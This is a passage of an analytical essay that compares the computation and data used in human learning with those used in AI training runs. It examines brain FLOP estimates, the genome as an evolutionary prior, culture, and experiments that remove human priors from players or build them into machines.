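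Thirty years is about 10⁹ seconds, so a brain running at 10¹⁵ FLOP per second would perform about 10²⁴ FLOP in that time. This is the usual figure for lifetime learning, and Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) uses it to judge how far AI training could improve. Counting only waking hours up to age 18 would cut the figure to about a third, a small change compared with the uncertainty about the brain's speed.

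For comparison, Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI development, estimates that the largest training run it knows of used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train Grok 4, which xAI released in 2025. An earlier Epoch table lists GPT-4.5 at 6.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP and, more speculatively, Claude Opus 4 at 1.5 × 10²⁶. When companies don't publish enough detail, Epoch often estimates training computation from a model's benchmark scores. In a check on models with known training computation, these estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average.

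Numbers for 2026 are scarcer. Ritchie (2026), in *AI leaders say they want to be transparent*, complains that almost none of the past year's leading models has even a crude public estimate, and that the existing estimates can be off by a factor of 30. Parekh (2026), in *AI Loops 101 (Part 3)*, cites a New York Times figure of nearly 10²⁷ calculations for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. BackslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform* on LessWrong, reports that Anthropic said in December that most of the Claude models it released this year used no more than 10²⁶ FLOP, including reinforcement learning. Another user, Vladimir Nesov, replied that the strongest models could have used more, since Anthropic said only "most".

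| Brain's speed (FLOP a second) | Lifetime learning (FLOP) | Grok 4 ÷ human | GPT-6 Astra ÷ human |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹³ (low end of the signal count) | 10²² | 50,000 | 100,000 |
| 10¹⁵ (central figure) | 10²⁴ | 500 | 1,000 |
| 10¹⁷ (high end of the signal count) | 10²⁶ | 5 | 10 |
| 10²¹ (under 10 percent chance that more is needed) | 10³⁰ | 0.0005 | 0.001 |

Using the central estimate, the largest training runs used 500 to 1,000 times as much computation as a person uses in their first thirty years. The ratio for data is far larger. DeepSeek's V4 was trained on about 250,000 times as many words as a 13-year-old has encountered. But the ratio for computation could be almost anything between the values in the first and last rows of the table.

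Like the data ratio, the computation ratio depends on what companies choose to spend. Training computation for leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI, and GPT-4 used only about 21 times the human figure. These totals cover the final training run but not the experiments that led up to it, which can use a lot of computation. Epoch AI thinks GPT-5 took less training computation than GPT-4.5, but probably more once experiments are included. The human total similarly omits whatever evolution contributed.

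It is fairer to compare the skills that people and AI models gain from the same amount of computation. DeepSeek-V2, a language model from 2024, took about 10²⁴ FLOP to train, the same as the central estimate for a person. It was trained on far more text than anyone could read, but it couldn't do a few weeks of ordinary office work on its own. If the central estimate is right, people gain more practical ability from the same computation, though DeepSeek-V2 learned many more facts.

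### A large network with little data

The rule of thumb for training cost, six times the number of parameters times the number of data points, helps explain why the two ratios are so far apart. Forethought treats the brain as a network with 10¹⁴ parameters, one for each synapse, that receives one data point a second for 30 years. The rule then gives:

6 × 10¹⁴ × 10⁹ = 6 × 10²³ FLOP

Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion parameters and took 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train, which implies about 15.6 trillion tokens. It was trained on 15,600 times as many data points as the brain in this calculation, but it has about 250 times fewer parameters. Its training therefore took only about 60 times as much computation as the brain's learning.

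The brain's total comes out close to 10²⁴ FLOP, but this doesn't independently confirm Carlsmith's estimate, because both calculations multiply a number of synapses by the seconds in 30 years. Carlsmith's 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, divided among 10¹⁴ synapses, is ten FLOP per synapse per second, and the rule of thumb happens to use six.

Brains and language models differ so much in their ratio of network size to data because they face different constraints. Human lifespans limit how much experience a person can have, but evolution could add synapses, which use more energy. AI companies have had plenty of text and a limited number of chips, so they train smaller networks on more data. In this calculation, the brain uses 6 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per data point, and Llama uses about 2.4 × 10¹² per token. The brain may therefore achieve its high sample efficiency by sacrificing compute efficiency.

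Forethought calls the brain "severely undertrained". According to a scaling law for language models, the optimum is about 20 tokens per parameter, whereas the brain gets one data point for every 100,000 synapses. If the law applied to brains, a smaller network trained on much more data could reach the same performance with about 30,000 times less computation.

This is hard to believe if taken literally. Dividing 6 × 10²³ by 30,000 gives 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, about what OpenAI used to train GPT-1 in 2018, going by the New York Times figures that Parekh cites. People are far more capable than GPT-1. Either a second of experience is worth much more than a token, or the brain's learning follows a different law, a possibility that Forethought acknowledges. In the second case, the brain's size can't be the whole reason people learn from so little data.

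### What counts as a data point?

One data point per second is an arbitrary choice, and other choices change the result a great deal. The table holds the brain's parameter count at 10¹⁴ and varies only the amount of data.

| What counts as one data point | Number | Computation (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| A token of language, up to age 18 (Patel's 200 million words) | 2.7 × 10⁸ | 1.6 × 10²³ |
| A second of experience, for 30 years | 10⁹ | 6 × 10²³ |
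| An image, at ten a second for 30 years | 10¹⁰ | 6 × 10²⁴ |
| A token from any of the senses, up to adulthood (100 billion, within Patel's range) | 10¹¹ | 6 × 10²⁵ |
| Four bits of signal from the eyes, up to age 12 | 6 × 10¹⁴ | 3.6 × 10²⁹ |

The last row would require the brain to perform around 10²¹ FLOP a second, a million times Carlsmith's central figure. The rule of thumb fails here because it assumes that processing each data point uses every parameter. At 10¹⁵ FLOP a second, the brain could use all 10¹⁴ synapses on fewer than two data points a second. If it processes ten images a second, it can use only about a sixth of its synapses on each. Dividing experience into smaller data points therefore makes the brain look like a smaller network trained on more data, which is closer to how language models learn.

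### Is a synapse worth a parameter?

The calculation also depends on treating synapses as parameters, but a synapse may store less than a parameter does. The engineer Jacob Cannell guesses in *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2* that the brain's capacity is about 10 terabytes, which is less than one bit for each of 10¹⁴ synapses, while developers usually store a parameter in 4 to 16 bits. Brains also can't reuse the same connections in different places. An image-recognition network can learn once what an edge looks like and apply that across the whole picture, but the visual cortex needs separate synapses for each part of the scene. This duplication inflates the brain's parameter count, but probably not by much, because the visual cortex is a small part of the brain.

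Other evidence suggests that estimates based on synapse count are too low. In 2021 David Beniaguev and colleagues trained artificial networks to imitate a detailed simulation of a single neuron from the cortex. Imitating it well took a network with five to eight layers, apparently because a neuron's branches do a lot of processing before it fires. Carlsmith discusses an earlier version of this work and notes that it could suggest about 10²¹ FLOP a second for the whole brain. Human learning would then take 10³⁰ FLOP, about a thousand times as much as the largest AI training run.

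That experiment measured how hard it is for an artificial network to copy a neuron, and nobody ran the reverse test of how many neurons it takes to copy an artificial network. It also didn't establish which details of the neuron's behaviour matter for thinking. Byrnes suspects that many of them don't. He points out that engineers may need 22 parameters to describe the physics of a transistor, but in a computer the transistor only has to switch on and off. Carlsmith similarly points out that counting a computer's low-level activity in this way could overestimate what it does. On balance, he finds the arguments for figures below his range stronger than those for figures above it.

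Byrnes guesses that a single gaming card could train human-level AI from scratch. Whether that is plausible depends partly on how much computation human learning takes. A high-end AI chip, which is generally faster than a gaming card, performs about 10¹⁵ FLOP a second. It would need four months for 10²² FLOP, 32 years for 10²⁴ and more than 3,000 years for 10²⁶. So Byrnes's guess requires either that the brain's computation be near or below the bottom of Carlsmith's range, or that a learning algorithm exist that needs much less computation than the brain's. The card would also need enough memory, which Carlsmith's estimates assume is available.

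### Is the brain already close to the limit?

Cannell doubts that anyone will find a dramatically better algorithm. He argues against Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, who thinks the brain is about half a million times less energy-efficient than physics allows. Cannell replies that if the brain performs 10¹⁴ synaptic operations a second on 10 watts, cutting its energy use a millionfold would leave too little energy for each operation to be reliable on conventional hardware. Reversible computers, which avoid erasing bits, could in theory do better, but he expects them to be impractically large, slow or prone to errors.

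This argument is about hardware, and a brain could use energy efficiently while running a mediocre learning algorithm. On algorithms, Cannell argues that evolution tried designs for hundreds of millions of years and found similar solutions in distantly related animals. AI researchers then arrived at much the same solution, neural networks, so he doubts that a radically better one remains undiscovered. He estimates that human-level training takes 10²⁴ to 10²⁶ FLOP on current chips and notes that GPT-4, which he considers an early form of AGI, used about 10²⁵.

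But evolution searched only among designs that work in living tissue, where signals are slow and each synapse can adjust only to what happens near it. Forethought guesses that escaping these limits could make learning 3 to 100 times more efficient, though computer chips have limits of their own, such as slow access to memory. More recent training runs also suggest that current algorithms don't yet match the brain. GPT-6 Astra used about ten times as much compute as the top of Cannell's range, and it still can't do some work that people learn to do. For that work, even his highest estimate implies that current methods need at least ten times as much compute as human learning.

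## Did evolution do the pretraining?

All of these comparisons count human data only from birth. But a newborn is the product of hundreds of millions of years of natural selection among animals with brains, while a language model starts from random numbers. If selection shaped the newborn's brain roughly as pretraining shapes a network, a fair count of human data would include the experience of every ancestor, and the 100 million words a child encounters would be closer to fine-tuning.

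In *A critique of pure learning and what artificial neural networks can learn*, the neuroscientist Anthony Zador (2019) bases this case on animals that are competent almost from birth. A colt can walk within hours, a squirrel can jump from tree to tree within months, and a spider can hunt without learning how. Zador doubts that even a very clever learning algorithm could learn these skills from so little experience, and concludes that most animal behaviour comes from the genome. Some of his best evidence is that closely related species of deer mice dig very different burrows, and pups raised by foster mothers of another species still dig like their biological parents. On this view, training a neural network corresponds to evolution and learning combined, and Zador suggests that "supervised evolution" would be as good a name for it as "supervised learning".

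Human infants also start with some abilities. They can tell faces apart soon after birth, and monkeys that have never seen a face prefer faces to other objects when they first see both. *Complex computation from developmental priors* lists human fetuses' responses to face-like patterns alongside newly hatched turtles' movement towards the sea. The evidence about objects is harder to interpret. In the 1980s the psychologist Renée Baillargeon showed infants of about four months a screen that swung backwards towards a box. They looked longer when the screen seemed to pass through the space where the box stood, as if they expected the hidden box to still be there. Critics replied that the infants may have looked longer because they preferred a movement they had already seen. A four-month-old has also been awake for more than a thousand hours, so the infants may have learned about objects from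 experience.

Some leading AI researchers use the same comparison to explain why models need so much text. In an October 2025 interview with Patel, *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, Andrej Karpathy, an early member of OpenAI, cited a zebra that runs after its mother minutes after birth. Karpathy doesn't know how to rerun evolution, so he settles for pretraining models to imitate internet documents, which he calls "crappy evolution". Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, made a similar point to Patel in February 2026, in *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*. He said that language models start as random weights, whereas a human brain starts with regions already connected to particular inputs and outputs. He places pretraining somewhere between human evolution and human learning. He considers the difference in sample efficiency a real puzzle but guesses that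 it doesn't matter, because trained models adapt well to what is in their input.

The animal examples are better evidence for built-in skills than for quick learning. A colt's first steps don't show how fast it could learn something its ancestors never did. Zador himself calls humans an outlier, since they spend more time learning than perhaps any other animal. Many of the skills in the argument from human learning, such as driving and writing software, are too recent for natural selection to have trained people for them directly. It could only have supplied something general that makes many kinds of learning faster.

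### What the genome can store

A short calculation tests Patel's reply that the genome is too small to hold a pretrained network. DNA uses four letters, so each letter carries two bits, and the human genome has about 3.1 billion letters:

3.1 × 10⁹ letters × 2 bits = 6.2 × 10⁹ bits, or about 0.78 gigabytes

The 3-gigabyte figure in *The data black hole at the center of AI* counts a whole byte per letter, which makes the genome look four times larger than it is. *Lost in translation* compares the true amount to an old compact disc. People carry two copies, one from each parent, but the copies are so similar that the second adds little information. Only part of the genome concerns the brain. Between 1 and 2 percent of the letters, or 8 to 16 megabytes, code for proteins, though some of the remaining DNA controls when and where cells make each protein.

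Patel guesses that leading models have about 5 trillion parameters. At one byte per parameter, such a model would take up 5 terabytes, about 6,500 times the capacity of the genome. A complete wiring plan of the brain wouldn't fit in the genome either. Identifying one neuron among 10¹¹ takes 37 bits, so by Zador's calculation a list of where 10¹⁴ synapses connect would take 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits, about 600,000 times what the genome holds.

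Small animals don't have this problem. The roundworm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons, and a table of which connect to which needs at most about 90,000 bits. Its genome can hold about 200 million. Cleverer animals don't need larger genomes either, since the marbled lungfish's genome is more than 40 times the size of ours. Zador takes this as a hint that a small genome may be an advantage, because it can carry only general rules.

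In the interview, Karpathy at first said that evolution must have some way of encoding the weights of our neural networks in DNA. When Patel replied that the genome had no room for them, Karpathy agreed and said that DNA must hold something far more compressed, including learning algorithms that take over after birth. So the storage reply rules out the most literal version of the pretraining objection, in which people inherit the equivalent of a trained model.

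### Why a short description can be a strong prior

Evolution may still have contributed a lot. A prior that takes little space to encode can rule out an enormous number of possibilities and so greatly reduce the data a learner needs.

Suppose a forager wants to learn which mushrooms are poisonous from twenty yes-or-no features, such as whether the cap is red. There are 2²⁰, or about a million, possible kinds of mushroom. A rule has to label each kind safe or poisonous, so the number of possible rules is 2 to the power of 1,048,576. A standard result in learning theory gives a number of examples that is enough to find a good rule:

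*m* = (ln *H* + ln(1/*δ*)) / *ε*

Here *H* is the number of rules the learner considers, *ε* the share of new cases it may get wrong, and *δ* the acceptable chance of failure. The result assumes that one of the rules is exactly right, that the examples are a random sample of the cases the learner will face, and that the learner picks any rule that fits all the examples.

The proof is short. A bad rule, one that is wrong in more than a share *ε* of cases, fits a random example with probability less than 1 − *ε*. It fits all *m* examples with probability less than (1 − *ε*)ᵐ, which is at most e^(−*εm*). There are at most *H* bad rules, so the chance that any of them fits every example is less than *H* × e^(−*εm*). Setting this bound equal to *δ* and solving for *m* gives the formula.

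If *ε* and *δ* are both 1 percent, the formula gives 73 million examples for a forager with no prior, for whom ln *H* is about 727,000. That many examples are guaranteed to be enough. The true requirement is lower but still in the millions, because without a prior the forager has no basis for a guess about a kind of mushroom it hasn't seen. If all kinds are equally common, it has to see about 98 percent of them and guess the rest, which takes about 4 million random finds.

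Now suppose the forager assumes from birth that a mushroom is poisonous exactly when certain features are present and certain others are absent, and that the rest don't matter. Each feature can then have one of three roles, which leaves 3²⁰, or about 3.5 billion, rules. That makes ln *H* only 22, so 2,700 examples are enough. The assumption fits in one sentence and cuts the data needed more than a thousandfold, whereas a table with the right answer for every mushroom would take 131 kilobytes.

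The genome's size therefore limits how many facts people can inherit much more than it limits how much their priors can reduce the data they need. But the prior has to be roughly true. If real mushrooms don't follow a rule of this kind, the second forager will never learn to identify them, however many it finds. Every learner takes a risk like this because, by a theorem Zador mentions, no learning algorithm can do well on every possible kind of data.

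The small size of the genome also supports the argument for better algorithms. An idealised program could simulate every possible genome of this length growing into a separate learner. It would give the learners' predictions equal weight at first, then shift weight towards the learners that predict their experience best. One of these learners would grow from the human genome, so the program's total penalty for wrong predictions could exceed that learner's by at most 6.2 billion bits, however long it ran. At four bits per token, that is the information in about 1.5 billion tokens of text, less than a ten-thousandth of the 33 trillion tokens that DeepSeek used for V4. The comparison is loose because the extra errors could be spread over much more data. But it suggests that an ideal learner could make up for the lack of a human genome with far less data than companies now use.

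Nobody could run this program, since it would have to simulate far more learners than there are atoms in the universe. A prior the size of a genome contains little information, but finding the right one could take an enormous amount of computation.

### Growing a skilled network from a small genome

*Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck* (Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues, including Zador, 2024) tests whether a small set of rules can produce a skilled network. It uses two networks. The larger one, with about 600,000 weights, did a task such as reading handwritten digits. The smaller one, with about 2,000 parameters, acted as the genome. Each neuron in the larger network had a label of ones and zeros, loosely modelled on the molecules that growing nerve cells use to recognize each other. The smaller network received the labels of two neurons and calculated how strongly to connect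 them.

The researchers trained the larger network for a few steps, then trained the smaller one, which served as the genome, to reproduce the resulting weights. They rebuilt the larger network from these imperfect copies and repeated the cycle. Eventually, the smaller network could produce a digit reader that was 94 percent accurate before any training of its own. Ordinary training from random weights reached 98 percent, and guessing would give 10 percent. With a genome about 1,000 times smaller than the larger network, untrained accuracy was still 79 percent. Accuracy dropped to chance when the researchers shuffled the weights, so the skill depended on which neurons the genome connected.

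The method also worked on harder tasks. A network for recognizing objects in photographs, built from a genome 92 times smaller than the network itself, scored 76 percent before training, compared with 89 percent after full training. In the video game BeamRider, the untrained network played almost as well as a trained one even when its genome was about 3,500 times smaller.

The results on learning speed are more mixed, and they matter more for the comparison with people. Networks built from a genome started with more skill but improved no faster than ordinary networks that had reached the same level. A genome trained on digits slightly slowed learning to recognize clothing. But the genome trained on photographs cut the training needed to recognize house numbers from about 20 passes through the data to one, as did copying all the photo network's weights. When networks inherited only the first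 layer, those given the compressed version reached 50 percent accuracy after 3.2 passes, compared with 4.8 for those given a direct copy.

A simulated cheetah trained to run as fast as possible showed a similar effect. With ordinary training it often learned to tumble forwards or slide on its back, but with compression it only ran normally. When Shuvaev and colleagues increased gravity by half, the compressed version adapted much faster, because the other had to unlearn tumbling and sliding. So compressing a network into a small genome sometimes keeps the general part of what it has learned and discards the rest, as an inherited prior for learning would need to do.

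These experiments are still far from biology. The brain would need about 600,000-fold compression, while the most extreme successful case achieved 3,500-fold. The gap may be smaller than it looks, because the smallest workable genome grows only with the logarithm of the number of neurons. The training method is less realistic because it writes what a network has learned back into the genome, whereas animals can't pass on their memories through DNA. The experiments therefore show that small genomes for skilled networks exist, but not that natural selection could find them. In *Distilling a Modular Reservoir Through a Genomic Bottleneck* (2026), a small generating network produced recurrent networks, which feed their own activity back into themselves. These did as well as directly trained ones, and their weights were far easier to compress.

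*NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024) describes a variant in which the genome specifies a range of likely values for each connection instead of a fixed value. This is closer to a prior, because experience can then determine the exact value.

### What evolution may have supplied

One possibility is the architecture, or how the brain is wired before it learns. Convolutional networks, which reuse the same connections across a whole picture, were based partly on studies of the visual cortex, and their design takes only a few lines of code. Work on vision by the neuroscientist Doris Tsao builds in further assumptions, such as that surfaces form the boundaries of objects and can hide one another, in the hope of needing less training.

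Evolution may also have found a better learning rule than backpropagation. The brain's rule is unknown, but it probably isn't backpropagation, because neurons don't seem able to send error signals backwards through the network in the way backpropagation requires. But a rule that suits slow, noisy cells isn't necessarily better on a computer, and so far biologically plausible alternatives haven't matched backpropagation in large models.

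Adam Marblestone, who heads the research organization Convergent Research, thinks AI researchers have paid too little attention to what the brain learns to do. He told Patel, in *Adam Marblestone — AI is missing something fundamental about the brain* (2025), that machine learning researchers favour mathematically simple goals, such as predicting the next token. He suspects that evolution built many specific goals and rewards into the brain, for different areas and stages of development. An infant might first learn to follow faces, then to make eye contact, and then to learn words from the people whose eyes it follows. With a curriculum like this, children would learn more from each hour of experience without having a better learning rule.

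It isn't obvious how a gene could reward something as abstract as an expert's respect, since the genome contains no concept of an expert. Marblestone's answer comes from Byrnes, who divides the brain into a part that learns, mainly the cortex, and an older part that steers it with built-in reactions. In the case of spiders, the steering part has a crude visual detector that makes a person flinch when something small and dark scuttles towards them. Another area learns to predict the flinch a moment in advance, using everything the cortex has learned. Since the cortex has learned a concept of spiders, the word "spider" alone can soon set off the prediction, although no gene refers to the word. Evolution only had to supply the detector and the machinery for learning to predict the flinch.

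This would explain how such a small genome can matter so much. Patel points out that a reward function can be a single line of code, so a thousand of them would take up little space. Marblestone also cites surveys of the mouse brain in which cell types were far more varied and specialized in the steering regions than in the cortex, as one would expect if genes specify the wiring of the steering regions in detail while the cortex learns. But a survey of cell types can't show that the steering circuits make learning more efficient, because they could exist mainly to keep the animal fed and out of danger.

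Games with rare rewards provide some direct evidence. Agents with a built-in reward for novelty have learned to play games at which earlier programs failed, because these agents keep exploring even when the score doesn't change. They still needed far more practice than a person. Marblestone calls his view a hunch, and Byrnes himself seems to attribute most of the human advantage to an undiscovered way of learning and planning with a model of the world.

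### How much comes from culture?

People also inherit knowledge that isn't in their genes. When most animals die, nearly everything they have learned is lost. Quintin Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, argues that people escaped this limit through culture. He assumes that a brain updates itself twice a second, or about 1.2 billion times in a twenty-year generation, while natural selection makes only one update. If even one part in 10,000 of what people learn survives them, culture would accumulate knowledge about 100,000 times faster than evolution. The calculation treats one brain update as equal to one generation of selection, which nobody has measured, but the difference is so large that the conclusion could hold even if that assumption is far off.

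Pope argues against the idea that AI might suddenly leap ahead as humans did. He thinks the human leap happened because culture preserved a huge amount of learning that had previously been lost. AI companies don't waste learning on that scale, so he sees no similar gain available to them.

The essay *Limits to Learning* goes further and claims that there is little or no difference in individual intelligence between humans and chimpanzees. On this account, people seem cleverer because they have an inborn urge to imitate and earlier generations worked out what was worth imitating. Almost nobody would invent counting to a hundred alone, even though it seems easy. Europeans used Roman numerals for over a thousand years before adopting a better system from elsewhere.

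Culture is a good explanation for why a modern child can learn more in ten years than an equally gifted child could 20,000 years ago. It explains less of the gap between people and language models, because models learn from the same culture and receive far more of it. Any cultural advantage people still have must come from how they receive the material, for instance from a teacher who chooses a child's next exercise and corrects the child's mistakes. Culture also can't fully explain the difference between people and chimpanzees, since chimpanzees raised in human homes have learned some signs but hardly any grammar. If chimpanzees lack the urge to imitate, as *Limits to Learning* implies, then that urge is itself a prior from evolution, and possibly a very compact one.

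### What would be left to find?

If evolution gave people a prior that explains why they learn so quickly, an AI with an equally good prior could also learn from little data, so there would still be room to improve AI's data efficiency. But the improvement might come from wiring rules or rewards rather than a better way of adjusting weights, and researchers would have to find it without hundreds of millions of years of evolution. Patel's separate objection, that even pretrained models need too much data for each extra skill, doesn't depend on what the genome contains.

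Karpathy thinks pretraining gives a model both knowledge and the ability to solve problems, and that too much knowledge may hold it back. He would like to strip out most of the knowledge and keep what he calls the "cognitive core". If pretraining is a substitute for evolution, this core corresponds to the genome, and the trillions of training tokens mostly supply facts that no genome could contain.

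A compact prior could still be hard to find. The genome's 0.78 gigabytes is small for a language model, but it is a lot for people to design. At 40 bytes a line, it would be about 20 million lines of code, with 200,000 to 400,000 for the protein-coding part alone. If quick learning depends on a few general principles, such as convolution in vision, researchers could plausibly discover them one at a time. But they might have to search much as evolution did if it depends on thousands of small adjustments that work only in combination.

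Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, estimated what such a search could cost at most. Ajeya Cotra wanted to know how much computation it would take to train transformative AI with 2020 methods, and used evolution as one of six points of comparison. Because most animals in our ancestry were tiny, she assumed that an average ancestor did about as much computation as a nematode worm and that about 10²¹ of these animals were alive at any time. Together they would have performed about 10²⁵ FLOP a second:

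10²⁵ FLOP a second × 10¹⁶ seconds ≈ 10⁴¹ FLOP

This is about 10¹⁴ times the computation reported for GPT-6 Astra. Training computation would have to keep growing fivefold a year for another 20 years to reach it. At 10²⁴ FLOP per lifetime, the same amount would be enough to simulate the learning of 10¹⁷ people, about a million times as many as have ever lived.

Sempere (2022) objected in *A concern about the “evolutionary anchor” of Ajeya Cotra’s report* that the total covers only the animals' neurons, although a simulation would also have to compute the world they live in. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum copy of the post replied that the world might not need much detail, since AI could play fairly simple games for an enormously long time. It is an open question whether simple games would select for general learning.

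*Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*, an unfinished draft by Ahuja and Schmidt, uses energy to estimate an upper limit on evolution's computation. If living things had used all the energy the Earth has received from the Sun and computed as efficiently as the human brain, they could have performed 6 × 10⁴⁰ FLOP. With the efficiency of the whole human body, the figure is 2 × 10⁴⁰. Ahuja and Schmidt think both figures are too high, because most organisms turn energy into computation less efficiently than people do. The estimate is a useful check because it doesn't depend on the number of worms. An earlier estimate, which used the physical minimum energy for computation, gave a limit 10,000 to a million times higher.

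A deliberate search should need far less compute than any of these totals. Natural selection has no gradient to show which change to a genome would help. It also wasn't selecting for intelligence most of the time, and nearly all of Cotra's 10⁴¹ FLOP comes from the ordinary activity of small animals. Researchers can test ideas on small networks and start from designs that already work. Experience since 2020 also suggests that comparisons with biology can lead to overestimates of the compute AI needs. According to Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Cotra's report got a great deal right, but its central forecast of AGI in the 2050s no longer seems plausible.

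Even so, 10⁴¹ isn't a guaranteed maximum. Evolution may have been lucky on Earth, and people can only look back from a planet where it produced intelligent life. On most similar planets, the same amount of computation might produce nothing more intelligent than a fish.

The compute needed to reproduce the human prior also depends on how much of that prior is specifically human. Marblestone thinks a mouse's cortex is already much like ours and that few genes separate people from chimpanzees, so the last step to humans may have been mostly a larger cortex and some adjusted rewards. If he is right, most of evolution's search went into a learning system that all mammals share. An AI that learned new tasks as readily as a mouse might then be close to one that learned like a person. But if current networks already have an equivalent of the mouse's cortex, supplying what they lack could take much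 less than 10⁴¹ FLOP.

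## What happens when human priors are removed, or given to machines?

If people learn quickly because of what they already know, they should learn more slowly when that knowledge stops being useful, and machines should learn faster when given it. Researchers have tested both predictions, mostly with video games, because a programmer can change what a game looks like without changing how it works.

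### Taking priors away from people

Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, built a game in which the player has to pick up a key and then reach a door, climbing ladders and avoiding spikes and a monster. They made other versions by changing the graphics or the controls, but kept the layout and the shortest route the same. They recruited 120 people online for each version. Each person played only one version and had to work out the goal for themselves.

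| Change to the game | What players could no longer rely on | Average time (minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 1.8 |
| Game turned on its side | Things fall downwards | About 3 |
| Arrow keys reversed | The left key moves the figure left | About 3 |
| Ladders need a zigzag of key presses | Knowing how to climb a ladder | 3.6 |
| Objects and ladders shown as plain blocks | Recognizing a key or a monster | 4.3 |
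| Background texture looks like platforms and ladders | Seeing where one can stand or climb | 4.7 |
| Misleading pictures, such as ice cream for spikes | Recognizing objects, with false clues added | 6.1 |
| Textured background, and no two platforms look alike | Things that look alike behave alike | 7.6 |
| Plain blocks, with dummy blocks all over the platforms | Seeing which things are objects at all | 7.7 |
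| All the visual clues about objects hidden together | All of the above except gravity and controls | 20 |

Players' most useful knowledge was about what is worth trying. In the original game, nearly everyone fetched the key before going to the door, but when plain blocks replaced the objects, only 42 of 120 people did. The blocks still stood out from the background, so players could go and touch each one. Adding dummy blocks removed that clue and again nearly doubled the time players took.

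When every object clue was hidden, players moved around almost at random and died 40 times on average, compared with about three times in the original game. Many said they could finish only by memorizing the route. So many gave up that the researchers raised the payment from $1 to $2.25. The average finishing time of 20 minutes probably understates the difficulty, because it excludes people who gave up.

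The full game was too hard for the learning programs of the time, so Dubey and colleagues compared people and machines on a smaller one. People finished it with about 3,000 key inputs, or 6,500 when the graphics gave no clues. An agent with a built-in reward for curiosity needed about 4 million in both cases. This is a slight underestimate because the average includes only successful runs.

Hiding the objects or the usable surfaces made no significant difference to the agent either. But it needed nearly twice as much practice when similar things no longer looked alike. Dubey and colleagues attribute this to its convolutional network, which processes a pattern the same way wherever it appears. This is a built-in prior, so the agent did not start out completely blank.

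People playing the hardest version also had a lot of prior knowledge they could use. Things still fell downwards, the left key moved the figure left, and players knew that games have goals. The researchers also made a version with reversed gravity and scrambled keys, and had great trouble finishing it themselves, although they had played an earlier version hundreds of times.

The experiment measures the effect of all the knowledge people bring to a game, whether inherited or learned in childhood. People have to learn that keys open doors, for example. Babies seem to expect objects to move as connected wholes by about two months, but can't tell a safe step from a cliff until about 18 months. Dubey and colleagues noticed that removing the priors that appear earliest in infancy hurt players' performance most. This could mean that evolution supplied the most useful priors, or that babies learn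 the most useful things first.

Priors can also hurt performance. In another small game, 30 people saw a princess, assumed that she was the goal and went straight to her, which ended the game. A program that pressed keys at random collected almost four times as much reward because it wandered into hidden prizes.

### Building priors into a machine

*Human-Level Reinforcement Learning through Theory-Based Modeling, Exploration, and Planning* (Tsividis, Loula and colleagues, 2021) describes EMPA, a program with human-like assumptions built in. EMPA assumes that a game consists of objects of various types, that objects affect each other only when they touch, and that objects of the same type behave alike. It allows for objects that chase or avoid others. It has a list of 14 things that can happen on contact, such as one object destroying or teleporting another, and it assumes that a game ends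 when some type of object runs out. It has to learn which of these possibilities apply to the game it is playing.

EMPA represents each possible set of rules as a short program. It starts by assigning them all equal probability, then shifts probability during play towards those that best predict what happens. To learn more, it plans to bring together types of object that it has not yet observed touching. It then simulates possible futures under the most probable rules, searching for a series of moves that wins the game or tests something new. The search gives extra credit for reaching subgoals and for getting closer to them.

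With ten types of object, more than 3.6 × 10³⁷ games are possible, but about 125 bits of information are enough to identify one. EMPA assumes that two types always interact in the same way, so a single collision can often show how they interact.

Tsividis and colleagues compared EMPA with 300 people on 90 simple games. All players saw the objects as plain coloured blocks, and the colours varied from person to person so that they gave no hints. Learning efficiency was the share of levels a player completed multiplied by the number of levels completed per move. EMPA's efficiency was within a factor of ten of people's on 79 of the 90 games, and higher than people's on about two thirds. DDQN, a standard deep reinforcement learning program, was more than 100 times less efficient than people on 67 games and more than 1,000 times less efficient on 45. In a game based on *Zelda*, people and EMPA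 finished within 500 moves, while DDQN took 100,000 moves to complete four levels and had not completed the fifth after a million.

The games in this experiment had no recognizable pictures, such as a key that looks like a key, but most people still learned each game within minutes. This supports Dubey's finding that general assumptions about objects matter more than knowledge of particular objects.

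EMPA had two large advantages over the deep learning programs. It received a list of objects and their positions, so it didn't have to learn to see. The games were also written in the same description language that EMPA uses for its guesses about the rules, so the right rules were nearly always among those it considered. Tsividis and colleagues leave open whether the approach would work in environments that fit its assumptions less well. But knowing what kinds of rules to expect was not enough by itself. EMPA failed on many more games when the researchers replaced its exploration strategy with mostly random moves, or removed its planning shortcuts.

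In the LessWrong discussion of Knoche's post, a reader cited EMPA as evidence that priors explain human speed. One reply was that EMPA isn't a deep learning system, so it shows nothing about the sample efficiency of deep learning. Another reader answered that it does show something about people. If a well-known method such as Bayesian inference learns as fast as people once it has good priors, then people may not need an unusual learning algorithm. This inference is reasonable for simple games, but it leaves out the harder engineering problem of getting such priors into a neural network that starts from pixels or text.

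### Putting a prior into a neural network

McCoy and Griffiths tried this for language in *Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors into artificial neural networks* (2023, published in *Nature Communications* in 2025). They started from the program in *One model for the learning of language*, which learns formal languages (sets of strings that follow a rule, such as "one or more copies of AB"). The program prefers simple rules, and it can find word boundaries in an unbroken stream of syllables. It can learn many patterns from ten or fewer examples, but it can take up to seven days to learn a single formal language, and it cannot learn real English.

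McCoy and Griffiths used the program's prior to generate many random languages, most of them simple. For each language, they copied a neural network, trained the copy on some strings and tested it on others. They then adjusted the original network's starting weights so that a new copy would have made fewer mistakes on the test. After many rounds, the network could learn a new language quickly from its starting weights.

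In tests on 56 languages it had not seen before, the network learned from about as few examples as the symbolic program, and in at most two and a half minutes. An identical network with random starting weights needed about ten times as many examples.

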